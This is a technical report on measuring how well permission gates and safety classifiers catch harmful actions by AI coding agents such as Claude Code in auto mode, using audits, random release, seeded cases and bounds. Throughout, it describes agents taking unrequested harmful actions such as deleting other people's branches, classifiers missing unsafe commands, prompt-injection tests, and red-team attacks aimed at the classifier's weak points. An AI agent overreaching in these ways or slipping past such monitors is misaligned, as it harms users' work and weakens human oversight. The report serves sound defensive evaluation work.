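The researchers say they built the scenarios to be ambiguous, with permitted and forbidden targets close together, and they warn against comparing their 81.0% figure with the 17% that Anthropic measured on real cases. They also tested a single model, ran each request once, and used the classifier as it was in April 2026, before Anthropic reported strengthening it against Apollo's attacks. Claude Opus judged the actions, though a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

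The test environment also affects the number of unreviewed misses. Ji and colleagues kept the lists of jobs, services and stored files in ordinary project files, so an agent could delete one of these items by editing a file. That wouldn't happen in many real projects, but it would where files control live systems, as when a team describes its servers in code and a program applies every change automatically. The 36% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary programming, but such a team can't assume that its gate will check the dangerous actions.

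The classifier also missed unsafe actions within its coverage. It reviewed every command the agent used to delete branches but still allowed 17 of 22 unsafe deletions. The rate is uncertain with so few cases, but it suggests that a classifier that doesn't receive the server's list of branches has difficulty telling one person's old branches from another's.

Users' settings create further gaps. According to Anthropic, auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule allowing every Python program, and restores it when the user switches to another mode. The same command from the same user could therefore go to the classifier on Monday and run without review on Tuesday. The count of refusals would fall even if the agent and its work hadn't changed.

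### People who are not in the record

Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Neither a person nor a classifier reviews the agent's ordinary actions in those sessions, so the sessions add almost nothing to a log of refused actions, however risky the work is.

It isn't clear whether sessions that skip permission checks are more dangerous than others. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* tells developers to skip the checks only in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage. If most people follow that advice, leaving their sessions out makes agents look more harmful than they are on average. But Anthropic also says that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. People who bypass the checks for that reason are probably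 those who saw the most prompts. The record of human decisions then comes increasingly from people who have few prompts to answer or are unusually patient.

Some sessions are missing because the account holder did not consent to data use. Anthropic's study of flagged sessions, for example, covered only accounts that had opted in. Excluding the rest respects their choice, but a bank or a hospital is probably less likely to opt in than a student. The sessions with the most sensitive data may therefore be the least likely to appear, and a gate that performs well on the remaining sessions may be untested where a mistake would do the most harm.

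*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) concludes that buyers often can't rely on a vendor's figures to predict how a system will work for them, since the vendor usually developed it for a different population, task or setting. The paper cites a widely used model that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside evaluation, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. A company with unusual permissions or an unusual codebase should be equally careful with published figures about a gate.

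### Comparing flagged sessions

The people and events missing from a record matter even more when a team uses it to compare two gates. For example, Anthropic reports serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, and says the gap held at every level of severity it tested. A user would need the rate among all sessions to know whether auto mode is more than twice as safe, as these figures suggest.

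The two rates are connected by

harm rate among all sessions = share of sessions flagged × harm rate among flagged sessions + share of sessions with harm that was never flagged

Anthropic doesn't publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode. The next table shows why that matters. Its numbers are invented, except for the 6.3% and the 2.4%, which every row reproduces. It assumes 100,000 sessions in each mode and a flagging system that finds every serious harm.

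| Manual: flagged sessions | Manual: harmful sessions | Auto: flagged sessions | Auto: harmful sessions | Harm among all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 189 | 1,000 | 24 | Manual is 7.9 times as high |
| 1,000 | 63 | 2,625 | 63 | The same in both modes |
| 1,000 | 63 | 5,000 | 120 | Auto is 1.9 times as high |

In the first row, the flagged sessions greatly understate the advantage of auto mode. In the last, auto mode is more harmful, but thousands of false alarms lower the share of its flagged sessions that are harmful. The flagging system could produce these false alarms if it reacts to long sessions, since auto mode lets agents work for longer without stopping, or if it reacts to attempts that the classifier has already blocked. Manual mode could instead produce more false alarms if people stop an agent at the first odd command and the system flags the resulting arguments. Without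 the flagging rates, nobody outside Anthropic can tell which row is closest to the truth.

Missed harm can also distort the comparison. Suppose both modes have 100 harmful sessions, but the system detects 63 of them in manual mode and only 24 in auto mode, perhaps because users in manual mode see each action and complain in terms the system recognises. With 1,000 flagged sessions in each mode, the published percentages would again be 6.3% and 2.4%.

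Because people chose their own mode, the two groups may also have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems. If users did this, manual sessions would contain more production work and so more opportunities for production-level harm. That would make manual approval look worse even if it were just as good at stopping any given action. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes a similar difficulty in comparing groups of patients, where observational data alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels.

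The experiment with paid testers is better evidence on this point, because the classifier and the testers judged the same commands. It supports the claim that the classifier catches far more clearly dangerous commands than inattentive people do. The flagged sessions are consistent with that claim, but they add less support than the size of the gap suggests.

### Older gates and older agents

A record also reflects the period in which it was made. Until August 2026, a new Claude Code session normally asked a person for approval. From 14 August, new sessions on three of Anthropic's plans started in auto mode. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan did so, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Some uses, such as running Claude Code from a script, still started in manual mode.

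A log that spans those months contains decisions by two very different gates, so analysts can't simply pool them. The source of the human denials also changed. In July they came from almost anyone who hadn't changed the settings. By December they would come mostly from people who had chosen manual approval and from sessions that the classifier had handed over after repeated refusals. If people reject a larger share of prompts, it could mean that these users are more careful, that the handed-over sessions have more problems, or both.

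Changing the agent can remove the events needed to evaluate a gate. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) tests agents with instructions, some of them malicious, about retrying an operation. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, completed all 288 episodes correctly and never proposed an unauthorised action. The safeguard under test therefore had nothing to stop, so the episodes couldn't be used to measure how well it worked with that agent.

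Zero harmful proposals in 288 independent episodes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, and these episodes weren't fully independent, since the same 24 tasks recurred with different messages. Even at a far lower rate, an agent that takes thousands of actions a day could regularly make serious mistakes. If a team upgrades its agent and refusals drop to zero, the team has learned about the agent, but its evidence about the gate still comes from the old agent's mistakes, and the new agent's rarer mistakes may be of a different kind.

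### How a gate comes to confirm its own refusals

These gaps become harder to detect when a team uses the record to train the next gate. The loop has four steps:

1. The gate refuses an action, so nobody finds out whether it would have done harm.
2. The team labels refused actions as harmful and allowed actions as harmless, except where someone complained.
3. A new gate learns these labels and scores well on a test set that carries the same labels.
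4. The new gate goes into use, refuses the same kinds of action, and produces the next round of labels.

The invented example from the beginning, with 10,000 proposed actions, shows how misleading the scores can be. The old gate blocked 56 actions, 16 harmful and 40 harmless, and let through 4 harmful ones. Suppose nobody noticed those four. The table shows scores for two possible replacements for the gate, first using the log's labels and then using the correct labels.

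| | Exact copy of the old gate | Gate that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Recall by the log's labels | 56 of 56, or 100% | 16 of 56, or 29% |
| "Harmless" actions blocked, by the log's labels | 0 | 4 |
| True recall | 16 of 20, or 80% | 20 of 20, or 100% |
| Harmless actions blocked in truth | 40 | 0 |

A perfect gate looks dangerously lax when scored against the log's labels, and the four harmful actions it newly catches count as errors. A team that trusted these scores would keep the copy. Splitting the log into training and test sets wouldn't help, because both would contain the same kind of wrong labels. A larger log wouldn't help either, because it would only make the misleading scores more precise.

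De-Arteaga and colleagues defend a limited version of the second step. Where experts consistently make the same decision, so that the other outcome is almost never seen, they propose accepting the experts' prediction as the label. They reason that consistent agreement among knowledgeable people is often a sign that those people are right, though they acknowledge that it could also come from a shared misconception.

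An automated gate offers much weaker support for that assumption. A rule that blocks every deletion on a server is consistent even if it is a bad rule, and a thousand refusals by one classifier are closer to a single piece of evidence than to a thousand independent ones. Refusals by several independently developed gates would be stronger evidence, though less so if their developers had trained them on one another's decisions.

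Users can interrupt the loop by overriding the gate, but only when they care enough to object. When an agent recovers easily from a needless refusal, the user has no reason to release the original action, so the refusal stays in the log as an apparent success. Mistakes that cause little trouble each time are therefore the most likely to persist from one gate to the next. Breaking the loop requires outcomes or judgements that don't depend on the gate's decision, such as a careful review of randomly chosen actions.

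## Estimating the errors the record does not show

An audit sample is a set of allowed and refused actions that a team draws at random for careful review, so neither the gate's decisions nor users' complaints affect which actions get labeled. Reviewing the allowed actions can reveal harm that nobody noticed. It can't show what the refused actions would have done, so the team needs other methods to evaluate refusals.

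### Reviewing allowed actions at random

If reviewers examine *n* allowed actions and find *k* harmful ones, the estimated share of harm is *k*/*n*. Harm is so rare that *k* will often be zero, which doesn't mean that the true share is zero. If the true share is *p*, the chance that *n* independent draws contain no harmful action is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

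(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If reviewers examine 3,000 allowed actions and find none harmful, the upper bound on the harmful share of allowed actions is about 0.1%, or 1,000 in a million. To lower the bound to 10 in a million, the team would need to review 300,000 actions and again find none harmful. At two minutes per review, this would increase the review time from 100 hours to 10,000 hours.

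The bound on harm also gives a bound on recall. The hypothetical gate from the start of this report refused 56 actions and allowed 9,944. Suppose the team judges all 56 refusals and finds 16 harmful, then reviews a random sample of 3,000 allowed actions and finds none harmful. There could still be up to about 10 harmful actions among the 9,944, so the gate's recall is at least about 16/26, or 62%. The gate had let through four harmful actions, so its true recall is 80%. A random sample of 3,000 would miss all four about a quarter of the time.

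The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise all the harm they see. If they recognise only half of it, the bound doubles to 0.2%. If they were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, it would be about 0.7%. Reviewers who have time and can compare files and databases before and after the action should do much better.

The draws also have to be independent. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its models in auto mode on 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten runs of each, and no attack succeeded. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 72 separate results, and the bound would be about 4%. For the same reason, 3,000 actions from 60 long sessions are weaker evidence than 3,000 actions from 3,000 sessions.

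### Reviewing risky actions more often

In a purely random audit, reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless actions. The team can find more harm for the same effort by reviewing a larger share of the actions with high risk scores, but risky actions are then overrepresented in the sample. To correct for this, the team weights each reviewed action by one divided by the share of actions reviewed in its score band. The example below uses invented numbers for a gate that refuses every action with a risk score above 0.70.

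| Score | Actions | Reviewed | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.70, refused | 500 | 250 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 0.30 to 0.70, allowed | 4,500 | 900 | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Below 0.30, allowed | 95,000 | 950 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Among the reviewed actions, the gate had refused 100 of the 113 harmful ones, which suggests a recall of 88%. Applying the weights lowers the estimate to 56% (200 of 360).

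Begg and Greenes derived this correction in 1983 for verification bias in medical tests, where doctors follow up mainly on the patients who test positive. They estimate the share of ill patients separately for each test result and apply it to everyone with that result. For a gate, let *r* be the share of actions it refuses, *h*ᵣ the share of reviewed refusals that are harmful, and *h*ₐ the share of reviewed approvals that are harmful. Then

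recall = *r* × *h*ᵣ / ( *r* × *h*ᵣ + (1 − *r*) × *h*ₐ )

The table does the same with three score bands instead of two verdicts.

This works only if the reviewed actions in each band resemble the unreviewed ones. They should if the team picks actions at random within the band, but not if it picks the ones users complained about. Assuming that unreviewed actions are harmless is worse. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) discusses medical models whose developers counted every untested patient as healthy. Doctors have tested women too rarely for heart disease, so a model that learns from such labels may recommend testing fewer women. Likewise, a company that reviews database commands closely but rarely reviews file edits could conclude that file edits are safe.

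The band with the largest weight adds the most uncertainty to the weighted estimate. In the example, the single harmful action found below 0.30 stands for 100 others. If the sample had missed it, the estimated recall would have been 77% instead of 56%. Finding one harmful action in a sample of 950 is consistent with about 3 to 560 in the whole band, so the recall could be between 24% and 76%, before counting the uncertainty in the other two bands. The team can narrow this range only by reviewing more of the actions that look safe.

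### Releasing some refusals at random

Reviewers of a refused action have to guess what would have happened if it had run. Letting a few refused actions run, chosen at random, could show whether the refusals were needed. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May have included a refusal by the classifier, and takes this as evidence that the classifier "is doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But the figure would be the same if most of those refusals were needless.

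The team should release only actions it can reverse, and run them in a sandbox. It could run the refused branch deletion on a disposable copy of the repository, for example, and ask the user afterwards whether anything they needed is missing. Each refused action *i* gets a known chance *e*ᵢ of release, and a random number decides. Let *R*ᵢ be 1 if the team releases the action and 0 if not, and let *Y*ᵢ be 1 if the action is harmless and 0 if it is harmful. The estimated number of needless refusals is

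sum of *R*ᵢ × *Y*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ over all refusals

A harmless action runs with probability *e*ᵢ, adding 1/*e*ᵢ to the sum, and otherwise adds nothing. On average it therefore adds *e*ᵢ × 1/*e*ᵢ = 1, which is what it should contribute to the count. A harmful action always adds zero. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, and it requires the random number to be independent of whether the action is harmful.

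Suppose the gate refuses 400 actions, the team releases 20 of them at random, and 16 prove harmless. Each refused action had a 5% chance of release, so each harmless one represents 20 refusals, and the team estimates that about 320 of the 400 refusals were needless. With only 20 releases, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of needless refusals is 58% to 92%, or about 234 to 368 refusals.

Stripe, a payments company, has used this method in fraud screening. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains that once Stripe began blocking payments with high fraud scores, it could no longer tell how many of them were fraudulent. The blocked payments were also missing from the next model's training data. In his example, when a year-old system was retrained on the remaining data, the new model did much worse than the old one, though both used the same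 features and algorithm.

Manapat illustrates the solution with invented figures. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above the cut-off, and the system releases 5% of these, or 5,000. Cardholders later dispute 4,000 of the 5,000 as fraud, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were probably fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below the cut-off and go through. The system's recall is therefore 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. Stripe also gives the released payments a weight of 20 when it trains its next model.

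Releasing a uniform 5% of blocked payments lets through too many that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat therefore recommends releasing a larger share of those just above the cut-off, where the model is least certain, and hardly any of those with the highest scores. For every payment, the system stores the score, the chance of release, what the model would have done and what actually happened. A developer can then test any number of models on the same released payments, because the weights don't depend on which model is being tested.

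Random release can give wrong estimates when an action is retried. Fraudsters often try the same card many times, so Manapat advises releasing or blocking a whole payment session together. Agents also retry. If each attempt has its own 5% chance of release, an agent that proposes much the same deletion three times has a 14% chance of getting it through, so a weight of 20, which assumes a 5% chance, is too high. The team should make one draw per task and apply it to every attempt.

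Very small release rates also make the estimate unstable. At a release rate of *e*, each harmless action adds (1 − *e*)/*e* to the variance of the count. This is 19 when *e* is 5% and 999 when it is 0.1%. Stripe's estimates of its precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window sometimes jumped, and Manapat traced the jumps to single payments with very large weights entering or leaving the window. If the system releases one in 10,000 of the payments with the top score, each released payment counts as 10,000.

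Stripe can also cap its losses. Manapat imagines a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for deliberate fraud losses. A company could similarly budget time for restoring deleted branches, but it couldn't sensibly budget for sending customers' passwords to a stranger.

If the team may never release an action, its *e*ᵢ is zero and there is nothing to weight, as with the vague deletions that the gate always refused. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. A statistician can't use data on released burglars to estimate how many of these people would return to court without assuming that the two groups behave alike. Likewise, if 100 of the 400 refusals were attempts to send secrets outside the company, the team can't release any of them, and what it learns from the other 300 doesn't apply to those 100.

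### When to stop releasing

Each released action may turn out badly, so a team has to decide how long to keep releasing them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) derives the best policy for a simplified case in which all the actions are alike. A released action is worth 1 − *c* if it turns out well and −*c* if it turns out badly. A blocked action is worth 0, and its outcome stays unknown. If later actions count slightly less than earlier ones, the best policy is to start lenient, become stricter as outcomes accumulate, and stop releasing actions permanently once the success rate looks too low.

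For example, suppose *c* is 0.8, so that releasing actions does more good than harm only if more than 80% of them are harmless, and suppose each case counts 1% less than the one before. If 6 of the first 8 released actions were harmless, the team should continue even though 75% is below 80%, because the true rate could easily be 90%. If 750 of the first 1,000 were harmless, the team has little left to learn and should stop.

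If later cases count as much as earlier ones and the stream never ends, however, the best policy never refuses every case, because the benefit of discovering a mistake lasts forever. Wei also cites earlier work which found that a fixed cut-off with no randomness can make later policies worse than they need to be, much as a gate's refusals can become self-confirming. These results all assume that enough good outcomes can offset a bad one, which is another reason to limit random release to actions with small, reversible effects.

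### Planting known cases

For actions too dangerous to release, a team can estimate recall by placing known harmful actions, called seeded cases, among real ones and measuring the share of seeded cases that the gate catches. Anthropic did this in its experiment with paid testers.

Suppose a team seeds 200 harmful actions and the gate catches 160. The gate's estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval from 74% to 85%. If the gate also caught 16 real harmful actions in the same period, there were probably about 16 / 0.80 = 20 in total, and 4 got through. This assumes that the gate catches real harmful actions as easily as seeded ones. If it catches only 40% of the real ones, there were about 40, and 24 got through.

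Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and tells the screener whether they caught it. The practice, called threat image projection, also keeps screeners alert, which matters because people overlook things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

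Seeding can change the recall it is meant to measure. If one real request in 500 is harmful and the team adds one harmful seeded case for every 50 real requests, a human reviewer sees harmful requests about eleven times as often as before. The reviewer will probably catch a larger share of them, so the measured recall will be higher than the recall in weeks without seeding. A classifier that judges each action separately doesn't have this problem, though it could still react to an earlier seeded case that remains in the session's history.

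Seeded cases can differ from real ones in other ways too. An inserted command may be unrelated to the agent's task, and a reviewer who has read the transcript may notice. A real mistake usually arises from the task, as the branch deletion did. People who write harmful commands for tests also tend to make them obvious. Anthropic says that the attacks Apollo Research inserted were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, which could make them easier to recognise than ordinary overreach. But Apollo also designed them to find the classifier's weak points, which would make them harder to catch, so no fixed correction can account for the difference.

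The most realistic seeded cases are past incidents moved into new sessions of the same kind, with the names changed. Even these come from incidents that somebody noticed. The team should mark seeded cases in the log so that later analysts don't count them as real attempts, and should keep them from running if the gate allows them.

### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

When several people review the same kind of request, some refuse less often than others. The lenient reviewers approve some actions that strict ones would have stopped, so the outcomes of those actions can be observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses these outcomes in a method called contraction, which compares a new model with human decision-makers at the same approval rate.

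Suppose a company randomly assigns 10,000 deletion requests to each of two reviewers. The lenient reviewer approves 9,000, of which 450 do harm, and the strict reviewer approves 8,000, of which 320 do harm. The company can use these results to test a new gate.

1. Take the 9,000 requests that the lenient reviewer approved, since these all have outcomes.
2. Have the new gate give each of them a risk score.
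3. Remove the requests with the highest scores until 8,000 remain, which matches the strict reviewer's approval rate of 80%.
4. Count the harmful requests among those 8,000 and divide by the original 10,000. If 200 remain, the gate's failure rate is 2.0%.
5. Compare this with the strict reviewer's failure rate, 320 in 10,000, or 3.2%.

The gate does better than the strict reviewer at the same approval rate. The team didn't need outcomes for requests the lenient reviewer refused, because the gate only removed requests from those the lenient reviewer had approved, whose outcomes were all known. The comparison is also fair if the strict reviewer knows things that aren't in the log, since the outcomes of the requests the strict reviewer approves reflect that knowledge.

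Contraction can't estimate how the gate would perform at an approval rate above 90%, because no reviewer approved more than that. It also leaves the lenient reviewer's 1,000 refusals in place. If the new gate would have approved many of these, the test wrongly counts that person's refusals as the gate's own. The method is therefore most reliable when the most lenient reviewer refuses very few actions.

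The more serious requirement is that actions are assigned to reviewers at random. If the strict reviewer handles production databases and the lenient one handles test machines, the strict reviewer's failure rate will be higher for reasons unrelated to judgement. Claude Code's users approve their own agents' actions, so the people who refuse most may be those with the riskiest work. Contraction suits a company with a shared queue of approvals, but only if the company assigns them at random.

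Random assignment also lets us calculate the difference between two decision systems' errors when neither system's errors can be counted. D'Amour explains this result, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, for systems that operate side by side in a randomised trial, such as people with and without advice from AI. In the example, let *h* be the unknown number of harmful requests in each reviewer's pile, which is the same for both apart from chance. The lenient reviewer stopped *h* − 450 harmful requests, so the other 1,000 − (*h* − 450) refusals were needless. For the strict reviewer, the number of needless refusals is 2,000 − (*h* − 320).

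(2,320 − *h*) − (1,450 − *h*) = 870

The unknown *h* cancels, so the team can calculate the difference between the reviewers without knowing whether any particular refusal was needed. The strict reviewer prevented 130 more harmful deletions than the lenient one and made 870 more needless refusals. This method works only when both reviewers' decisions take effect, so it doesn't apply to a gate that has only been run in a replay.

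### Where reviewers always agree

Contraction depends on disagreement between experts, but experts agree about some actions. For these actions, De-Arteaga and colleagues would accept the experts' prediction as the label. They find them by training a model to predict the experts' decisions, which they can do because the log contains every decision. They use the experts' label where the model predicts less than a 5% chance of the decision that would reveal an outcome. For the rest, they use real outcomes, each weighted by one over its chance of being observed.

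Suppose this model shows that 150 of the 400 refused actions in the earlier example are ones that reviewers almost always refuse. The team labels all 150 harmful. It releases 25 of the other 250 at random, and 20 prove harmless. Applying that 80% rate to all 250, the team concludes that 200 of the 400 refusals were needless.

Now suppose that the reviewers all refuse every command that mentions "prod", including harmless ones on a test copy called "prod-copy", and that 100 of the 150 refusals are of these harmless commands. The true number of needless refusals is then 300. The team's records look the same in both cases, and adding reviewers with the same habit would only make the agreement look stronger.

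Most companies have just one person review each request, so what looks like agreement could be one busy reviewer's habit. A later version of the method, described in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), addresses this by estimating how much each expert's past decisions influence the model's prediction. It infers agreement only when the model is confident and its prediction draws on several experts' decisions.

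This can rule out a single person's bias but not one that the group shares. According to the paper, observed data alone can't establish that consistent experts are right, so people who know the field have to decide whether to trust them. For an agent's gate, that means writing down why reviewers always refuse a kind of action. Their verdict can be accepted without further evidence if the reason is "It sends credentials outside the company", but not if it is "the name looked dangerous".

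### Counting what two detectors both miss

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. The same calculation, called capture-recapture, applies when two detectors look for harmful actions independently. If the first catches *n*₁, the second catches *n*₂ and both catch *m* of the same ones, the estimated total is

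*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers offers a rare chance to check this, because every command was dangerous and the true total is known. Testers stopped 143 commands, the classifier 937, and both 137, so the estimate is

143 × 937 / 137 ≈ 978

The estimate of 978 is only 7% below the true total of 1,053, but a team that used it to work out how much harm it was missing would have underestimated that harm by a factor of three. The tester, the classifier or both stopped 943 of the commands, so the estimate implies that 35 got past both, when 110 actually did.

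The formula applies the classifier's success rate on the commands that testers caught, 137 of 143 or 96%, to the commands that testers approved. The classifier actually caught 800 of those 910 commands, or 88%, probably because the commands that testers caught were more obvious. The estimated total was nearly right only because the classifier caught most of the commands. Only six commands were stopped by testers alone, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole error, since the 95% interval for the number missed by both runs from about 16 to 78 and the actual number was 110.

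A team can show how much the answer depends on this assumption. Let *θ* be the ratio between the odds that the classifier stops a command the tester stopped and the odds that it stops one the tester approved. Then

missed by both = *θ* × (caught only by the first) × (caught only by the second) / (caught by both)

If the detectors are independent, *θ* is 1, and the formula gives 1 × 6 × 800 / 137 ≈ 35 errors missed by both. In the experiment, *θ* was about 3.1, which gives 110. A *θ* of 5 would give 175. In ordinary use nobody knows *θ*, because estimating it requires the number of errors that both detectors missed. The team can still report the result for several plausible values of *θ* instead of only for 1.

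The estimate also depends on the choice of detectors. Two classifiers that read the same command will tend to miss the same actions, which makes the estimate too low. A classifier and a program that compares the database before and after each command are less likely to miss the same actions, but if each mostly catches what the other misses, the estimate will be too high. People also have to confirm that the detected actions were harmful, because false alarms that only one detector raises inflate the estimate.

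### Reporting a range

When no assumption about the missing outcomes is credible, the team can report the best and worst cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed branch deletions, the gate refused 100 and allowed 900, and 9 of the allowed deletions did harm. The overall harm rate is 0.9% if none of the refused deletions would have done harm and 10.9% if all of them would have. The width of this range, 10 percentage points, equals the share of deletions that the gate refused.

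Ranges are more useful for comparing a new gate with the current one, because most outcomes are then known. As a graduate student, D'Amour consulted for a company that made small loans and wanted to test a model against its loan officers. When the model rejected a loan that an officer had approved, the company could check the repayment records to see which was right. The comparison was uncertain only for loans that the model would have approved but the officers had refused, since those loans were never made.

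Suppose a new gate would refuse 10 of the 900 deletions that the current gate allowed, including 6 of the 9 harmful ones, and would allow 20 of the 100 that the current gate refused. The new gate would let through between 3 and 23 harmful deletions, depending on how many of those 20 are harmful. The current gate let through 9, so the team can't tell which gate is safer. If the new gate would allow only 4 of the 100, the range would be 3 to 7. Leaving chance aside, it would then let through fewer harmful deletions than the current gate, even if all 4 were harmful.

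D'Amour gives the width of the range when errors of both kinds have a cost. If a harmful action that gets through costs 1 and a needless refusal costs *ℓ*, the width is

(1 + *ℓ*) × share of cases that the current system refuses and the new one would allow

With 20 such cases in 1,000 and *ℓ* = 0.1, the range of possible differences in average loss is 0.022 wide, because each of the 20 is either a new harm, which adds 1 to the total loss, or a needless refusal avoided, which subtracts 0.1. Data from two reviewers in a randomised trial can narrow the range further than data from the more lenient one alone, because each may have approved cases that the other refused.

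Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend this approach from a single comparison to all possible algorithms. They study decisions such as bail and lending, where a regulator may ask whether another algorithm would be as accurate and treat two groups more equally. Without assuming why some outcomes are missing, they test whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make the current algorithm one of the best available. If none would, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. If outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded characteristics, the range of possible answers narrows to one.

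Their method assumes the same values for the missing outcomes for every algorithm in a comparison, and the branch deletions illustrate why. The current gate's recall could be anywhere from 0% to 92%, depending on how many of the 100 refused deletions were harmful. For the new gate, which would allow 4 of those deletions, the range is 46% to 97%. Although the ranges overlap heavily, the new gate lets through at least two fewer harmful deletions than the current gate for any one set of outcomes. A team should therefore calculate the range of the difference between the gates rather than compare their separate ranges.

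Ranges also combine well with the other methods, because they are then needed only for the cases those methods can't test. In the random-release example, suppose the team may never release 100 of the 400 refused actions. It releases 15 of the other 300 at random, and 12 prove harmless, so about 240 of those 300 refusals were needless. The 100 could all have been harmful or all harmless, so the total number of needless refusals is between about 240 and 340, plus the sampling error from the 15 releases.

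## Setting the threshold for blocking

A lower threshold stops more harm but also blocks more harmless work. To choose a threshold, a team has to decide how much worse a missed harm is than a needless block.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, given everything the gate receives. Let *B* be the cost of blocking a harmless action and *M* the cost of letting a harmful one run. Allowing the action has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Blocking is cheaper when

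*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which means *p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett et al., 2026) applies this rule to code review. If approving a faulty change does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the reviewer should reject any change with at least a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of failing. Only the ratio of the harms matters, so a team can measure both in minutes. The numbers below are invented.

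| | Deleting local branches that the user can restore | Deleting server branches that hold the only copy of some work |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless block | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Cost of a missed harm | 10 minutes | 2,400 minutes, or a week's work |
| Block when the chance of harm is above | 2 / 12 = 17% | 2 / 2,402 = 0.08% |

An action with a 5% chance of harm should run in the first case but not in the second. If no amount of saved time could justify the harm, as with sending customers' passwords to a stranger, the threshold is zero and a fixed rule is simpler than a score.

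Many gates can also send a decision to a person. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) works through an example from Mozilla, where a failed automated test means either that a code change broke something or that the test is unreliable. Ignoring a real fault wastes two hours, withdrawing a good change wastes one hour, and asking a person takes fifteen minutes in either case. Ignoring the failure therefore loses the least time on average when the chance of a real fault is below 12.5%, withdrawing the change does when it is above 75%, and asking a person does in between. An estimate of 30% that should have been 50% makes no difference, because both lead to asking a person.

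That calculation assumes that the person answers correctly. If a question about the server branches takes one minute and the reviewer is always right, asking has the lowest expected loss when the chance of harm is between 0.04% and 50%. If the reviewer stops only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, asking is never the best option, because it takes up the user's time and the user usually approves a harmful deletion anyway.

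### Turning a score into a probability

The rule requires a probability of harm, and a gate's score may not be one. A score of 0.70 means a 70% chance of harm only if about 70% of the actions with that score are harmful. In the invented audit described earlier, 40% of the reviewed actions scoring above 0.70 were harmful, compared with 1.3% of those between 0.30 and 0.70 and 0.1% of those below 0.30. If those shares held for both kinds of deletion, a team using the costs above would block local deletions only in the top band. It would block server deletions whatever their score, because even the 0.1% chance of harm in the lowest band would be too high.

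If the gate is a language model, putting the penalties for wrong decisions in its prompt can change its estimate of the probability of failure. Kudum and colleagues tested this with four models and 720 code changes, half of which failed their tests. When they replaced equal penalties with a ten-to-one penalty for approving a faulty change, the models' stated probabilities of failure moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, although the evidence was the same. For three of the four models, this was clearly more than the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. One model often gave the threshold printed in the prompt as its estimate.

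Putting the penalty in the prompt also made the decisions worse, and all four models' decisions led to greater losses than rejecting every change would have. Kudum and colleagues then took the probabilities the models had given under equal penalties and applied the ten-to-one rule in code. This reduced every model's losses, but only to about the level of rejecting everything. A team should therefore ask the model only for a risk estimate and apply the penalties in code, though this won't make a weak estimate useful.

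### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose a gate has a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 0.4%, as Anthropic reports for its own classifier, and one action in 1,000 is harmful. Anthropic doesn't publish a base rate, so that last figure is an assumption. The share of blocks that are correct, called precision, is

(0.001 × 0.83) / (0.001 × 0.83 + 0.999 × 0.004) ≈ 17%

Out of a million actions, the gate correctly blocks 830 and needlessly blocks about 4,000. Its precision would be 68% if one action in 100 were harmful, and 2% if one in 10,000 were.

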